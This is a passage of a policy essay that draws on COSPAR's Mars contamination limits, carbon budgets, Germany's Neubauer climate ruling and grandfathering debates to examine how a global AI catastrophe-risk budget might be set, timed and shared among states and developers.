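- **P_S** is the chance that a microbe survives the vacuum, radiation and heat of the journey.
- **P_I** is the chance that the craft hits the surface, which is close to 1 for a lander and should be tiny for a flyby.
- **P_R** is the chance that the microbe gets out of the craft and into the environment.
- **P_g** is the chance that it then grows.

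Strictly, the product is the expected number of microbes that take hold, which nearly equals the probability that at least one does when it is far below 1. Hall's version applies the formula separately to each source of microbes on the craft and adds the results, because microbes sealed inside a component are less likely to escape than those on the surface.

Engineers could test several of these terms. In one programme they put measured quantities of microbes into rocket engines, fired the engines 22 times into a test chamber and counted the survivors. In another they shot tiny particles at contaminated pieces of spacecraft material to find out what a micrometeoroid would knock loose. But even the number of microbes on a spacecraft was hard to estimate. Estimates for a lander of the type NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s ran from 100,000 to 1 billion, according to NASA's history.

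The chance of growth was much harder to estimate, because it depended on conditions on Mars, which no lander had yet studied. Jaffe had put it at roughly 1 in the early 1960s, after tests with microbes in simulated Martian conditions. In 1970 the Space Science Board, which advised the US government, recommended 1 in 10,000 and admitted that knowledge of Mars was incomplete. By 1978 a National Research Council report gave 1 in 10 million for the polar caps, 1 in 100 million below the surface elsewhere, and less than 1 in 10 billion on the surface.

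Much depended on this one number. Suppose, for example, that a lander starts with 300,000 microbes and may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, and that each microbe has a 1 in 100 chance of both surviving the trip and getting out.

| Chance that a microbe grows | Microbes allowed on the lander | Sterilisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (Jaffe, early 1960s) | 0.01, or one microbe per 100 landers | 30 million-fold |
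| 1 in 10,000 (1970) | 100 | 3,000-fold |
| 1 in 10 million (1978, polar caps) | 100,000 | 3-fold |
| 1 in 10 billion (1978, surface) | 100 million | None |

The ceiling and the mission's share are the same in every row, so an official who chose the growth estimate could make the share either impossible to meet or no burden.

### Shares for single missions

NASA's Planetary Quarantine Officer divided the US share among missions according to their type and the number of similar missions NASA expected to fly. A contractor, Exotech Systems, kept a running record of the probability that past missions had contaminated each planet and calculated what remained for future missions. Hall says the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers, because accurate guidance often allowed flybys and orbiters to meet their limits without costly decontamination. Mariner 4, which flew past Mars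 in 1965, was allowed a 4.5 in 100,000 chance of contaminating the planet.

The two Viking missions, each with an orbiter and a lander, were first allowed a 7.2 in 100,000 chance apiece of contaminating Mars. NASA later raised this to 2 in 10,000 for the pair, or 1 in 10,000 each, because earlier Mariner missions to Mars had succeeded. Together they received 45 percent of the US allowance for Mars over the whole period, and a fifth of the world's total. Dividing the world's total equally among the 90 missions that Sagan and Coleman expected would have given each Viking about a ninth as much.

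Commenters on "Risk Contracts" asked whether a gamble should still count against a party that has survived it. Judging by the increase for Viking, NASA seems to have thought that it shouldn't count in full. Once a flyby has passed Mars at a safe distance, most of the danger it posed is over, and officials can free up the share of the limit they had set aside for it. AI developers could make a similar claim for a model they had run safely and then withdrawn. The claim would be weaker if anyone had copied the model, since the copies could still cause harm.

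Engineers then divided each mission's limit again. *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model* (Chamberlain, 1967) does this for a Mars mission planned for 1973, an early version of Viking. The memorandum splits the limit between the launch vehicle and two planetary vehicles, then splits each vehicle's share among the ways it could contaminate Mars. An orbit might decay too early, gas from the steering jets might carry microbes to the surface, or a puncture in the lander's protective cover might let microbes in. Most entries in the memorandum's diagrams have one space for the probability allotted to that failure and another for the engineers' estimate of it.

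Chamberlain acknowledged that testing to confirm such small probabilities would be "hopelessly long and costly". He also acknowledged that the chance that engineers had overlooked an important route to contamination might well exceed the small amount the plan reserved for surprises. Where no adequate model of a failure existed, the allotted figure served only as a guide to judgement. Chamberlain concluded that the model could not prove that a mission met its limit, but that this was no reason not to try.

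### The dispute over Soviet spacecraft

In March 1967, before COSPAR had formally adopted the total, *Planetary Contamination II*, a joint Caltech and RAND Corporation paper by Murray, Davies and Eckman, argued that strict American limits served no purpose. American controllers aimed their flybys to miss a planet and corrected the course later, so that a craft that failed on the way would fly past it. Soviet controllers did not, and their Zond 2 probe might have hit Mars. No American restriction could reduce the chance of contamination below the level Soviet flights had already created, so the United States would spend heavily for almost no reduction in risk.

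They proposed that the American contribution should equal some fixed fraction of the Soviet one, past and future. They also wanted the Soviet Union to release details of how it had sterilised Zond 2 and the Venus 3 probe. If it refused, they saw no logical alternative to relaxing the American rules. In the companion paper, *Planetary Contamination I*, Horowitz, Sharp and Davies (1967) called for looser limits on different grounds, arguing that Mars was more hostile to life than scientists had supposed.

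The Americans knew little about what the Soviet Union had done. In *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities*, written for a US contractor, Schalkowsky (1966) tried to estimate the contamination risk from Venus 3 using material that included reports from the magazines *Spaceflight* and *Aviation Week*.

Sagan and colleagues replied in June. They first pointed out that the two papers conflicted, because if Mars was too hostile for microbes to spread, then Zond 2 had not contaminated it and the Soviet Union had not used up the allowance. They then compared Mars to a dry forest. If one person throws a lighted match into it, those behind are still not free to throw their own, because the first may go out and a later one may start the fire. American landers would also be looking for the warm, wet places where microbes were most likely to grow, whereas a crashed probe would probably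 have come down somewhere ordinary.

The arithmetic supports Sagan and colleagues on this point. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that Soviet craft had already contaminated Mars. An American mission with a 1 in 10,000 risk of contamination could do further damage only in the other 70 percent of cases, so it would add 0.7 in 10,000 to the total risk. Sagan and colleagues accepted that American precautions would then be worth somewhat less and said that a small, proportionate relaxation could follow. Murray, Davies and Eckman were right that a 30 percent risk would have been 300 times a 1 in 1,000 limit, and that nothing the United States did could bring the total back under it. But additional risk could still do harm, so their conclusion holds only if contamination was already close to certain.

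Another flaw in the proposal to match a fraction of the Soviet contribution was that it would have let the less careful country set the standard for both. Sagan and colleagues thought that American restraint might persuade Soviet scientists to take more care, and that a relaxed policy would do the opposite. They suggested sharing advances in sterilisation and even supplying the Soviet Union with batteries that could withstand the process. Whether restraint has this effect matters just as much for AI, where some companies' policies already allow them to relax their safeguards if a rival does so first.

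COSPAR adopted the shared limit in 1969 without tying one country's limit to the other's conduct. It asked members to report their sterilisation procedures and calculations within six months after each launch. These reports could help officials keep a running total, but they came too late to stop a mission. The evidence that both countries kept to the limits is weak. Hall, who drew on a review by Soviet authors, wrote that officials in both countries tried to meet COSPAR's objectives, but listed allotments only for American missions.

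### Why COSPAR abandoned the total

The system ended because scientists could not agree on the chance that microbes from Earth would grow on Mars, rather than because a country openly exceeded its share. According to the National Academies, estimates of that chance varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. The Viking landers supplied the first substantial measurements from the surface after reaching Mars in 1976, but the 1978 estimates still relied on subjective judgement, and experts kept disputing them. NASA looked for a policy that depended less on mathematical models and proposed one to COSPAR in 1982. COSPAR accepted it in 1984.

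The new policy sorted missions into five categories by destination and type. Missions to bodies of no interest to the study of life's origins face no requirements. Missions to bodies where contamination could hardly matter need only paperwork. Flybys and orbiters bound for places such as Mars face moderate controls, and landers face stricter ones. The fifth category covers missions that return to Earth.

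By 2005 the rules for Mars set limits that technicians could check before launch. An ordinary lander could carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, and no more than 300 per square metre. A lander that looked for living organisms had to be heated enough to leave about 30 spores in total. An orbiter needed at least a 99 percent chance of staying in orbit for 20 years and a 95 percent chance of staying for 50, unless it was clean enough to be exempt. COSPAR still used the five categories when Stabekis described its policy in 2017.

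These rules are far easier to apply than a share of a probability, but they no longer limit the total. A hundred ordinary landers could carry 30 million spores even if each one complied. The change also didn't remove the need to estimate the chance of growth. The National Academies point out that anyone who accepts a given number of spores and wants the probability of contamination to stay below a given level has implicitly assumed a value for that chance. AI regulators make a similar trade-off when they use capability or compute thresholds instead of a limit on risk.

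### How far the comparison carries to AI

COSPAR had unusually few parties to satisfy. Two countries held 88 percent of the allowed contamination risk, and each government controlled its own spacecraft, so a NASA official could set a limit for a mission without negotiating with private owners. Most frontier AI developers, however, are companies. A state that accepted a share of a global limit on AI risk would have to impose it on firms with their own investors and plans, and new firms might appear every year.

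The stakes were also lower than they are for AI. Sterilisation was expensive, and a manager on the Viking programme recalled that it "made every component a brand new development". But no company lost a market because a lander flew late. Even so, within three years of the Florence meeting, scientists were arguing for looser limits, partly on the grounds that a rival was less careful. Developers and states that expect large profits or military advantages from AI would have much stronger reasons to make the same argument.

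The presumed chance that Earth microbes would grow on Mars mostly fell over time, so each mission used less of its share and nobody had to give anything up. New evidence about AI could just as easily show that systems already in use are more dangerous than their developers estimated. Several parties might then discover at once that they had exceeded their shares, and COSPAR's experience is no guide to what should happen next.

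Microbes carried to Mars would have harmed science, and perhaps Martian life, but not people. This made a small probability of failure easier to accept and to divide. COSPAR's later policy is much stricter where people could be at risk. For samples from a world that might hold life, it requires containment throughout the return journey and absolutely prohibits a destructive impact on Earth. It does not divide the chance that such a sample escapes among nations.

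## Annual limits and cumulative budgets

COSPAR could set a single total for the risk of contaminating Mars because it expected biological exploration to end in 1988. An AI risk budget would have no such end date, since people will probably go on building AI for as long as they can. The parties would therefore have to choose between an annual limit and a cumulative budget. Governments think of carbon in cumulative terms because warming depends on total emissions over time, but this reason mostly doesn't apply to AI.

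### Why carbon budgets are cumulative

Carbon budgets are cumulative because warming is nearly proportional to total emissions. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) uses a central estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne emitted in 2026 will therefore cause about as much lasting warming as a tonne emitted in 2046, so governments can be fairly flexible about when emissions occur.

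The remaining carbon budget is calculated from how much more warming the limit allows. Human activity had warmed the planet by about 1.24°C, averaged over 2016 to 2025. Forster and colleagues set aside another 0.10°C for future warming from causes other than carbon dioxide, which leaves 0.16°C under a limit of 1.5°C. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds 0.45°C, so the limit allows about 355 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People had already emitted 213 billion tonnes of that by the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks take up another 7 billion. These rounded figures leave about 135 billion tonnes. The published estimate is 130 billion from the start of 2026, for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C.

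The newest figure is slightly higher. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes. The project expects people to emit 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, a record according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). At that rate, the budget would last less than four years.

Even for carbon, scientists keep revising their estimate of the remaining budget, both up and down. People emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, yet Forster and colleagues' estimate stayed at 130 billion. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that scientists had found a smaller rise in human-caused warming than they expected, which roughly cancelled out the year's emissions. Since the start of 2020, however, the budget has shrunk by about 370 billion tonnes,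 although people emitted only about 250 billion. The estimate also depends on how far governments cut methane and other pollutants, which could raise or lower it by around 200 billion tonnes, more than the whole remaining budget.

### What a yearly risk adds up to

Yearly risks combine in the same way as the risks of independent developers. If the chance of catastrophe is *r* in every year that the world reaches safely, then over *N* years

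total risk = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

An annual limit of 0.1 percent, if fully used every year, gives a total risk of about 1 percent over ten years, 9.5 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) uses the same model with centuries in place of years.

A longer accounting period only slows the accumulation of risk. If states allowed a 1 percent risk per century and renewed the allowance each time, the total risk after ten centuries would be 9.6 percent. To limit the total permanently, they would need a lifetime budget that is never renewed. At a steady risk of 0.1 percent a year, a lifetime budget of 1 percent would last ten years.

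Such a budget can last indefinitely only if the yearly risk keeps falling. One schedule allows 0.5 percent in the first year and halves the limit every year after that, so the total never exceeds 1 percent. But the limit falls to about 1 in 100,000 by the tenth year and 1 in 100 million by the twentieth, and no regulator could tell whether developers were meeting it. A gentler schedule starts at 0.1 percent and cuts the limit by a tenth each year. It also adds up to 1 percent, because 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1.

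| Yearly risk | In year 10 | Total over 10 years | Total over 100 years | Total if it continues forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 0.1%, cut by a tenth each year | 0.039% | 0.65% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5%, halved each year | 0.001% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% divided by the number of the year | 0.05% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 100% |

The last row shows that a falling annual risk may not fall fast enough. Allowances of 0.5, 0.25, 0.167 and 0.125 percent pass the 1 percent ceiling in the fourth year, and if the pattern continues, their sum has no upper bound. The missing upper bound has little practical importance, because the cumulative risk would take about 800 million years to reach 10 percent. Negotiators should worry more about how quickly the risk falls in the first decades than about whether the series has a finite sum.

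The annual risk may not fall at all. Thorstad argues that the "time of perils" hypothesis is probably false. This hypothesis holds that the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster is high for a few centuries and then drops to a low level if humanity survives. Thorstad is concerned with the value of reducing such risks, but his doubt also raises a problem for a lifetime budget. If the risk from AI levels off at 0.01 percent a year, far below recent estimates, developers would still use up a lifetime budget of 1 percent in about a century, and states would then have to give up either the limit or the technology.

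### Whether surviving a risk refills the budget

A commenter on *Risk Contracts* objected that a budget of this kind should refill. Someone who drives to a cinema on Friday takes a small risk of dying on the road. By Saturday, the driver knows that the trip was safe and still has a whole life to risk, so on this view Friday's risk should not be subtracted from Saturday's budget.

The post's author disagreed. His scheme counts the best estimate of the share of possible futures that an action ruins, weighted by their probability. The driver died in some of the futures that were possible at the start of the trip, and arriving safely in another doesn't restore them.

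Each argument is right for a planner at a particular moment. Suppose states have agreed on a lifetime total of 1 percent, and their developers create a risk of 0.1 percent a year. Ten such years will almost exactly use up the total. If later governments refill the budget after every safe decade, the risk allowed is actually 9.5 percent over the first century, and it rises after that. A planner who decides before the first year therefore has to count every year's risk, as the author does, for the agreed total to limit the lifetime risk.

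If no catastrophe has happened after ten years, a planner has only about 0.005 percentage points of the budget left and would have to stop AI development almost completely. Yet an eleventh year at 0.1 percent is as dangerous as the first and may be just as beneficial. In Thorstad's model with constant risk, 0.1 percent a year gives an expected future of 999 more years, however long people have already survived. The commenter's argument is stronger here, because if the first year was worth its risk, so is the eleventh.

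The planners agree about every probability and disagree only because someone promised to keep to a total. A planner who weighed each year's benefits against its dangers would approve the eleventh year in advance if it was worth the risk, and would accept a 9.5 percent risk over a century from the outset. That may well be the more sensible approach for a single decision-maker.

The promise matters more when several parties share the budget. If each party's share were restored whenever the world survived, a developer would do best to use all of its share immediately. It would either get the share back or, if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to hold it responsible. Every developer could repeat this gamble as soon as its share was restored. A cumulative budget prevents this because a party that uses its share early has less left for later.

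New evidence about the risk is a good reason to revise a budget, but people learn little about a small risk from a decade without a catastrophe. Suppose experts consider it equally likely that the true risk is 1 percent a year or 0.01 percent a year. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability of the higher figure falls only from 50 to 47.5 percent, because the world would probably have survived in either case. The average estimate drops from 0.505 to 0.48 percent a year. That would justify a modest adjustment, far smaller than restoring the budget in full. Direct evidence about how AI systems work, or how well safeguards stop attackers, could justify a larger one.

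Carbon budgets don't raise this problem, because past emissions stay in the atmosphere and keep warming the planet. A country that has emitted heavily for ten years without suffering harm still has a smaller budget left. Most AI risk has no such lasting effect once the danger has passed. An AI budget would be cumulative only because the parties had agreed to count past risk, and they could later decide to stop counting it.

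### State risks and step risks

Some AI risk persists over time, and separating it from the rest helps show where each kind of limit fits. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between these two kinds of risk to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, if nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new condition, so people face it once.

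AI could create both state risks and step risks. If anyone can download a model that helps with making biological weapons, the danger continues for as long as people keep copies, which makes it a state risk. Switching on the first system capable of escaping all human control would be a step risk, because most of the danger would depend on whether its makers had got the design right. Waiting another year before using it would not in itself add to that danger.

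An annual limit suits a state risk because the underlying condition has no natural end, so there is no obvious period over which to total the risk. Regulators can instead compare each year's risk with that year's limit. They would still need to tighten the limit over time if they wanted to cap the total risk across all years.

An annual limit can be too strict or too weak for a step risk, which is incurred once rather than every year. Suppose that switching on a new kind of system carries a single risk of 0.5 percent, but that a successful system would reduce the standing risk from other AI from 0.1 to 0.01 percent a year, perhaps by defending against attacks. A limit of 0.1 percent a year would permanently forbid the step, even though taking it would lower the total risk over a century from 9.5 percent to about 1.5 percent. The reduction of 0.09 percentage points a year would offset the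 initial risk in under six years. An annual limit can also be too weak, because a developer could split the same transition into five stages of 0.1 percent and carry out one each year, complying throughout without making the transition any safer. A single limit on the total risk of the transition, however long it takes, avoids both problems.

By the same figures, each year of delay adds 0.09 points to the total risk, because the extra standing risk lasts a year longer. Waiting therefore reduces the total as long as another year of safety research would cut the risk of the step by more than 0.09 points. Halving the step's risk, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, would offset the added risk from more than two years of waiting.

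One reason to be careful with this argument is that a developer that wants to launch a dangerous system has a strong incentive to claim that it will end some greater danger, and nobody can check the claim until after the launch. A step can also create a new state risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a single transition, but the danger of nuclear war has lasted ever since. And if every new generation of AI is a separate transition, developers will take the supposedly single risk repeatedly, so at 0.5 percent per generation, a 1 percent budget covers two generations.

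States could combine the two kinds of limit. Under a ceiling of 1 percent over ten years, they might reserve 0.5 percent for specific transitions, each approved separately, and allow 0.05 percent a year for everything else. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a transition, because developers would otherwise describe each new system in whichever way allowed them more risk.

### Saving and borrowing

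A party may want to move part of its allowance from one year to another. It saves when it uses less now so that it can use more later, and it borrows when it does the reverse. For carbon dioxide, either move makes little difference to eventual warming if the party keeps to its total.

Climate policy leaves some room for a party to exceed the total and repair the damage, because people could in principle remove the excess from the air and bring the temperature back down. Forster and colleagues explain that such calculations assume removing a tonne has an equal and opposite effect to emitting one. This is probably accurate for a small overshoot, but some model studies have found that it holds less well for a large one, where removing an amount equal to the excess might not be enough.

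The world is unlikely to remove the carbon dioxide it emits beyond its budget. The UN Environment Programme concluded in October that warming is already sure to exceed 1.5°C at least temporarily, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Planting forests removes about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but deforestation releases more. Newer methods removed only 2 million tonnes in 2025, according to Friedlingstein (2026), who leads the Global Carbon Budget. At that rate, they would take more than 20,000 years to remove one year's emissions. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an assessment of governments' policies, warns of "irrecoverable overshoot". It projects warming of 1.9°C in 2100 even if governments keep every promise they have made.

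For AI, repayment in this sense is impossible even in principle, because nobody can remove a risk of extinction that people have already run. A developer that exceeds its allowance can only promise to take less risk later. Suppose it is allowed 0.1 percent a year for ten years, but uses 0.5 percent in the first year and promises to stay below 0.056 percent in each of the other nine. Judged from the start, the total is still about 1 percent. But the developer gets the benefit straight away, while everyone else has to rely on the promise. If the catastrophe happens in the first year, the developer will never make the later reductions. If it doesn't, the developer can fall back on the refilling objection and ask why it should make sacrifices for a danger that never materialised.

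Borrowing also concentrates risk in the years when people know least about making AI safe. The exception would be early work that produced better safety methods and so reduced risk in all later years. A government might reasonably approve an advance for such work if outside experts, and not just the developer, expected the reduction.

Saving is less dangerous, because developers hold back before they take the extra risk. But suppose five developers are each allowed a risk of 0.02 percent a year, save it for nine years and use all of it in the tenth. Their combined risk that year would be 1 percent. They would all release their most dangerous systems at once, probably in a race, and none could learn from another's mistakes. States could prevent this by letting each party carry over only one or two years' allowance.

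Anyone who accepts the refilling objection should also reject letting developers save unused risk allowance for later years. If a risk no longer counts against a developer's budget once the world has survived it, then avoiding that risk last year does not entitle the developer to take more risk this year. A workable agreement has to treat past risks and past restraint alike, though developers would no doubt prefer to have only their restraint counted.

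### The German climate ruling

A party that borrows from its own later allowance has less to use later, but when a budget runs for decades, the people who use it early may leave less for others who had no part in the decision. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered such a case in 2021, in a ruling known as *Neubauer* after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, one of the complainants.

A 2019 law required Germany to cut its emissions by at least 55 percent from their 1990 level by 2030. It set annual emission limits until then, but contained few rules for later years. The Federal Constitutional Court held that these provisions violated fundamental rights because they did not specify clearly enough how emissions would fall from 2031 onwards, according to its *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). Because almost everything people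 do causes some emissions, using most of the country's carbon budget before 2030 would force later governments to restrict people's lives severely to stay within what was left. The generous early limits therefore already threatened future freedom. The court said that the legislature should have taken precautions against these burdens, and gave it until the end of 2022 to write more detailed rules.

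The judges rejected the rest of the complaints. As the Ecologic Institute, a research organisation, points out, they found that the state had not breached its duty to protect people in the period up to 2030. In the view of the campaign group Germanwatch, they suggested but did not require that lawmakers work from a carbon budget. Parliament could still permit heavy emissions in the early years, as long as it planned a bearable path for the years after.

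A lifetime budget for AI could produce the same kind of burden. Suppose today's frontier developers use 0.9 percent of a 1 percent total within five years. A company founded in 2040, or a state whose AI industry was just starting, would have to share the remaining 0.1 percent forever with everyone else. If together they used 0.01 percent a year, it would run out in a decade. Governments would then have to either exceed the limit or ban most advanced AI, including systems that people might depend on for medicine or defence.

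By the Court's reasoning, states should set the limits for later years before the first developers use their shares. The early years could still get more. If the permitted risk started at 0.1 percent and fell by a tenth each year, the first decade would get about 65 percent of the total and all later years the remaining 35 percent. That split may or may not be fair, but later developers would at least know what they could count on, and negotiators would have to defend the split openly.

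The comparison with German emissions is imperfect, because later Germans can't escape the effects of earlier emissions, while later users of AI could vote to increase the budget. The early use would then expose them to more danger instead of restricting their freedom. They might also benefit from the early use. If today's developers use most of the budget on a single transition that makes AI much safer, their successors may need very little of it. Later developers have a stronger complaint if the early risk brings only faster products and larger profits.

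Later developers would also have trouble pressing such a claim. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) recognised that the state can have an "objective duty" to protect future generations, which binds the state even though no particular unborn person has a right to enforce it. The complainants succeeded because they were already alive and the restrictions would fall on them. Someone who might found an AI company in 2040 is much harder to identify. The German government revised the law within months of the ruling, but its successors changed it again. According to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, a coalition that includes Greenpeace, Neubauer and 55,000 citizens has brought a new case, arguing that the government has reversed parts of an amended law and no longer meets the standard the Court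 set. German citizens can at least ask a court to hold their government to an earlier plan. Unless an AI treaty created a similar body, later developers would have to rely on the goodwill of the states that had already used most of the budget.

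## Shares based on past activity

The states and developers that already lead in AI are likely to ask for shares that match their lead. Writers on climate policy use the term *grandfathering* for setting shares in proportion to past or present activity. Governments have handed out carbon permits and fishing quotas this way, although most philosophers who have considered it think it unfair. Grandfathering is harder to defend for AI than for carbon, because each share of an AI risk budget permits its holder to endanger other people.

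### Forms of grandfathering

Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, defines the rule precisely: each party may emit the same percentage of the total as it emitted before. If party *i*'s past activity was aᵢ and the budget is B, then

share of *i* = B × aᵢ ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ).

A country that produced 30 percent of past emissions gets 30 percent of permitted emissions, however small the new total is. If past activity and the budget are measured in the same units, everyone makes the same percentage cut.

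Knight calls grandfathering strong if only past use counts. In the moderate form, past use is always a reason for a larger share, but other reasons, such as poverty, can outweigh it. The weak form uses it only to break ties. Any of these rules could be permanent or apply only while the parties move to a fairer division. Knight finds the strong form plainly implausible, because it would deny poor countries the emissions required to meet their people's basic needs. Governments have generally used the moderate form, as in the Kyoto Protocol's limits based on 1990 emissions.

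### Free permits in the EU carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System is the best-known attempt to use grandfathering as a transition. Since 2005, companies in the system have had to hold a permit for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. They can sell any permits they don't need, so even those are worth money. At first, governments gave nearly all permits away. According to Knight, EU law required them to give away at least 95 percent from 2005 to 2007, and at least 90 percent from 2008 to 2012.

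Many companies received more permits than they needed to cover their emissions. *The EU Emission Trading System* (2020), a paper by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, estimates that they gained more than €25 billion between 2008 and 2015.

The EU later made auctions the default and described free permits as transitional. But free permits still made up more than 40 percent of the total in both the 2013–2020 and 2021–2030 trading periods, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020). They went to more than a few vulnerable industries. Agence Europe reported from the audit that the recipients produced 94 percent of the EU's industrial emissions. Auctions brought governments €42 billion between 2012 and mid-2019, and the European Court of Auditors noted that they would have received significantly more if industry had bought more of its permits.

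The EU now allocates free emission permits by comparing each company with the most efficient tenth of producers in its sector, rather than simply by past emissions. Companies that pollute more than this benchmark have to buy extra permits, as EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has presented new benchmarks for CO₂ emissions* explains. Under the guidelines proposed in 2026, free permits would cover about 75 percent of companies' emissions. A similar rule for AI would allow each developer as much risk as the safest developers create doing the same amount of work. It would remove most of the reward for past carelessness, but regulators would first have to measure both the work and the risk.

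The end date of the transition keeps moving. Free permits for industries that the EU also protects with a levy on carbon-intensive imports were due to run out in 2034, according to EUROMETAL's *Promise meets practicality in EC carbon policy overhaul*. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed to delay this until 2038, as Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports. Under the proposal, 15 percent of the free permits due for removal would return from 2028, according to Dwyer's Carbon Brief explainer *Q&A* (2026). To receive free permits for longer, companies would have to present climate investment plans. In November a leaked compromise contained concessions on free permits that environmental groups thought could undermine the EU's 2040 climate target, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*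 (2026). If the 2038 date becomes law, the transition will last 33 years.

The Commission's main reason for the delay is that companies might move production to countries with weaker rules. Carbon Market Watch argued in 2020 that there was no hard evidence of this. AI developers could make the same threat, and governments might believe them more readily, since a model is much easier to move to another country than a steelworks.

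### A claim from first use

*A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens, 2011) makes a moral argument for letting past users keep part of what they had. The argument draws on the philosopher John Locke, who thought people could come to own unclaimed land by working it.

1. The atmosphere began as a commons, and people made little use of its capacity to absorb greenhouse gases.
2. Someone may claim part of a commons by putting it to good use, provided that this makes nobody else worse off and that nothing goes to waste.
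3. The early industrial countries met both conditions. The first steam engine in England did no harm to anyone in Tuvalu.
4. Once further use would cause harm, nobody may expand, but existing users keep the claims they have already acquired.
5. Nobody can fence off part of the atmosphere, so these claims take the form of emission quotas based on past use.

Bovens tests the argument with the example of a lake that becomes crowded with boats. The community licenses the existing boats and makes newcomers buy a licence from someone who has one. This seems fair because a person without a boat can find another hobby, but a country without emission permits may be unable to escape poverty. Bovens therefore accepts that it would border on "moral madness" to hold Indians forever to a hundredth of American emissions per person because that had once been the ratio. On this view, past use is only one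 consideration and carries less weight with each generation, so quotas would start out unequal and gradually converge.

Knight objects that a right to claim unowned things is attractive only as long as everyone has it, and later generations find nothing left to claim. *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics* (Kamminga 2020) quotes two further objections from the philosopher Simon Caney. He argues that grandfathering ignores need, so it would keep poor countries poor, and that it rewards people for the behaviour that caused the problem, when those responsible should bear the burden. Kamminga also thinks "first come, first served" is a dubious principle, but defends a limited claim for the societies that worked out how to use coal and oil. These became resources only because of that work, and Kamminga thinks the societies deserve some credit for it.

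For AI, the argument fails at the third premise, which requires a period when people used the resource without harming anyone. The atmosphere could absorb some greenhouse gas with no noticeable effect on the climate, but even the first addition to the risk of global catastrophe harms people. If a developer adds a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that kills a million people, everyone exposed to it is worse off from the start, unless they get benefits that make up for it.

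A defender might reply that early AI systems did meet Locke's conditions, since the language models of 2019 were useful to some people and could hardly have caused a catastrophe. But because these models posed so little risk, they used almost none of the risk budget, and their makers acquired almost no claim to it. AI systems began to use a real amount of the budget only when they became dangerous, unlike steam engines, which used a real amount of the atmosphere's capacity while they were still harmless.

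Bovens considers a case closer to AI, in which farms spoil land that people in a nearby city need for recreation. He argues that if the city notices in time and stops new farms, it should leave the existing ones alone. This is plausible as long as the existing farms leave enough land for recreation. The argument doesn't help AI developers if present risk is already far above any ceiling states are likely to accept, because the existing activity is then the problem.

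The argument works better as a defence of past investment. Bovens imagines orchards that turn out to need more water than the area can supply. The growers would have to cut back, but their neighbours should give some weight to what they had invested. Similarly, a company that lawfully built a data centre might have a claim to go on using it for work that creates little risk. Kamminga's reasoning also suits AI in one respect, since AI systems are inventions. Inventors may deserve the profits from what they invent, but that doesn't entitle them to expose other people to danger, just as a drug company with a patent still has to show that its medicine is safe.

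### Expectations and the cost of cutting back

People also plan their lives around what the law allows. In *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) examine the belief of people in rich countries that they will be able to keep emitting at their usual level. In 2000 that level was 11.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, compared with 2.1 tonnes in developing countries. They calculate that limiting warming to 2.0 to 2.4°C would allow only 0.6 to 2 tonnes per person under an equal division, so people in rich countries would have to cut their emissions by 82 to 95 percent.

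Meyer and Sanklecha think this expectation is unjust, because it assumes more than a fair share, but still reasonable. People chose their careers and homes under stable laws that permitted high emissions, and had no good reason to expect a sudden change. Meyer and Sanklecha think the cuts are still needed, but that governments are limited in how they may impose them because the expectation was reasonable.

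Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, rejects Bovens's argument but reaches a similar conclusion about the short term. In his view, the citizens of industrial countries suffered an undeserved shock around 1990, when they learned that they would have to change their way of life drastically. He thinks that fairly well-off people who suffer such a shock should get time to adapt instead of compensation, and that this justifies a series of proportional emissions cuts from a reference year such as 1990.

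Frontier developers can't easily claim to be victims of a sudden limit. Many of them made safety promises at the Seoul summit in 2024, so they knew that limits might follow. Hospitals, schools and businesses that rely on AI have a better claim, since many of them had no say in how safely developers built it. They need the service to continue, and a state could allow this by letting existing low-risk systems keep running, without giving the developers a large share of the risk limit for their next generation of systems.

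Giving developers time to adapt is also more dangerous for AI. Suppose the ceiling is 0.2 percent a year and total risk starts at 4 percent a year. If states phase in the ceiling over five years, allowing 4, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.2 percent, the total risk over that period is 9.8 percent, compared with 1 percent if developers comply immediately.

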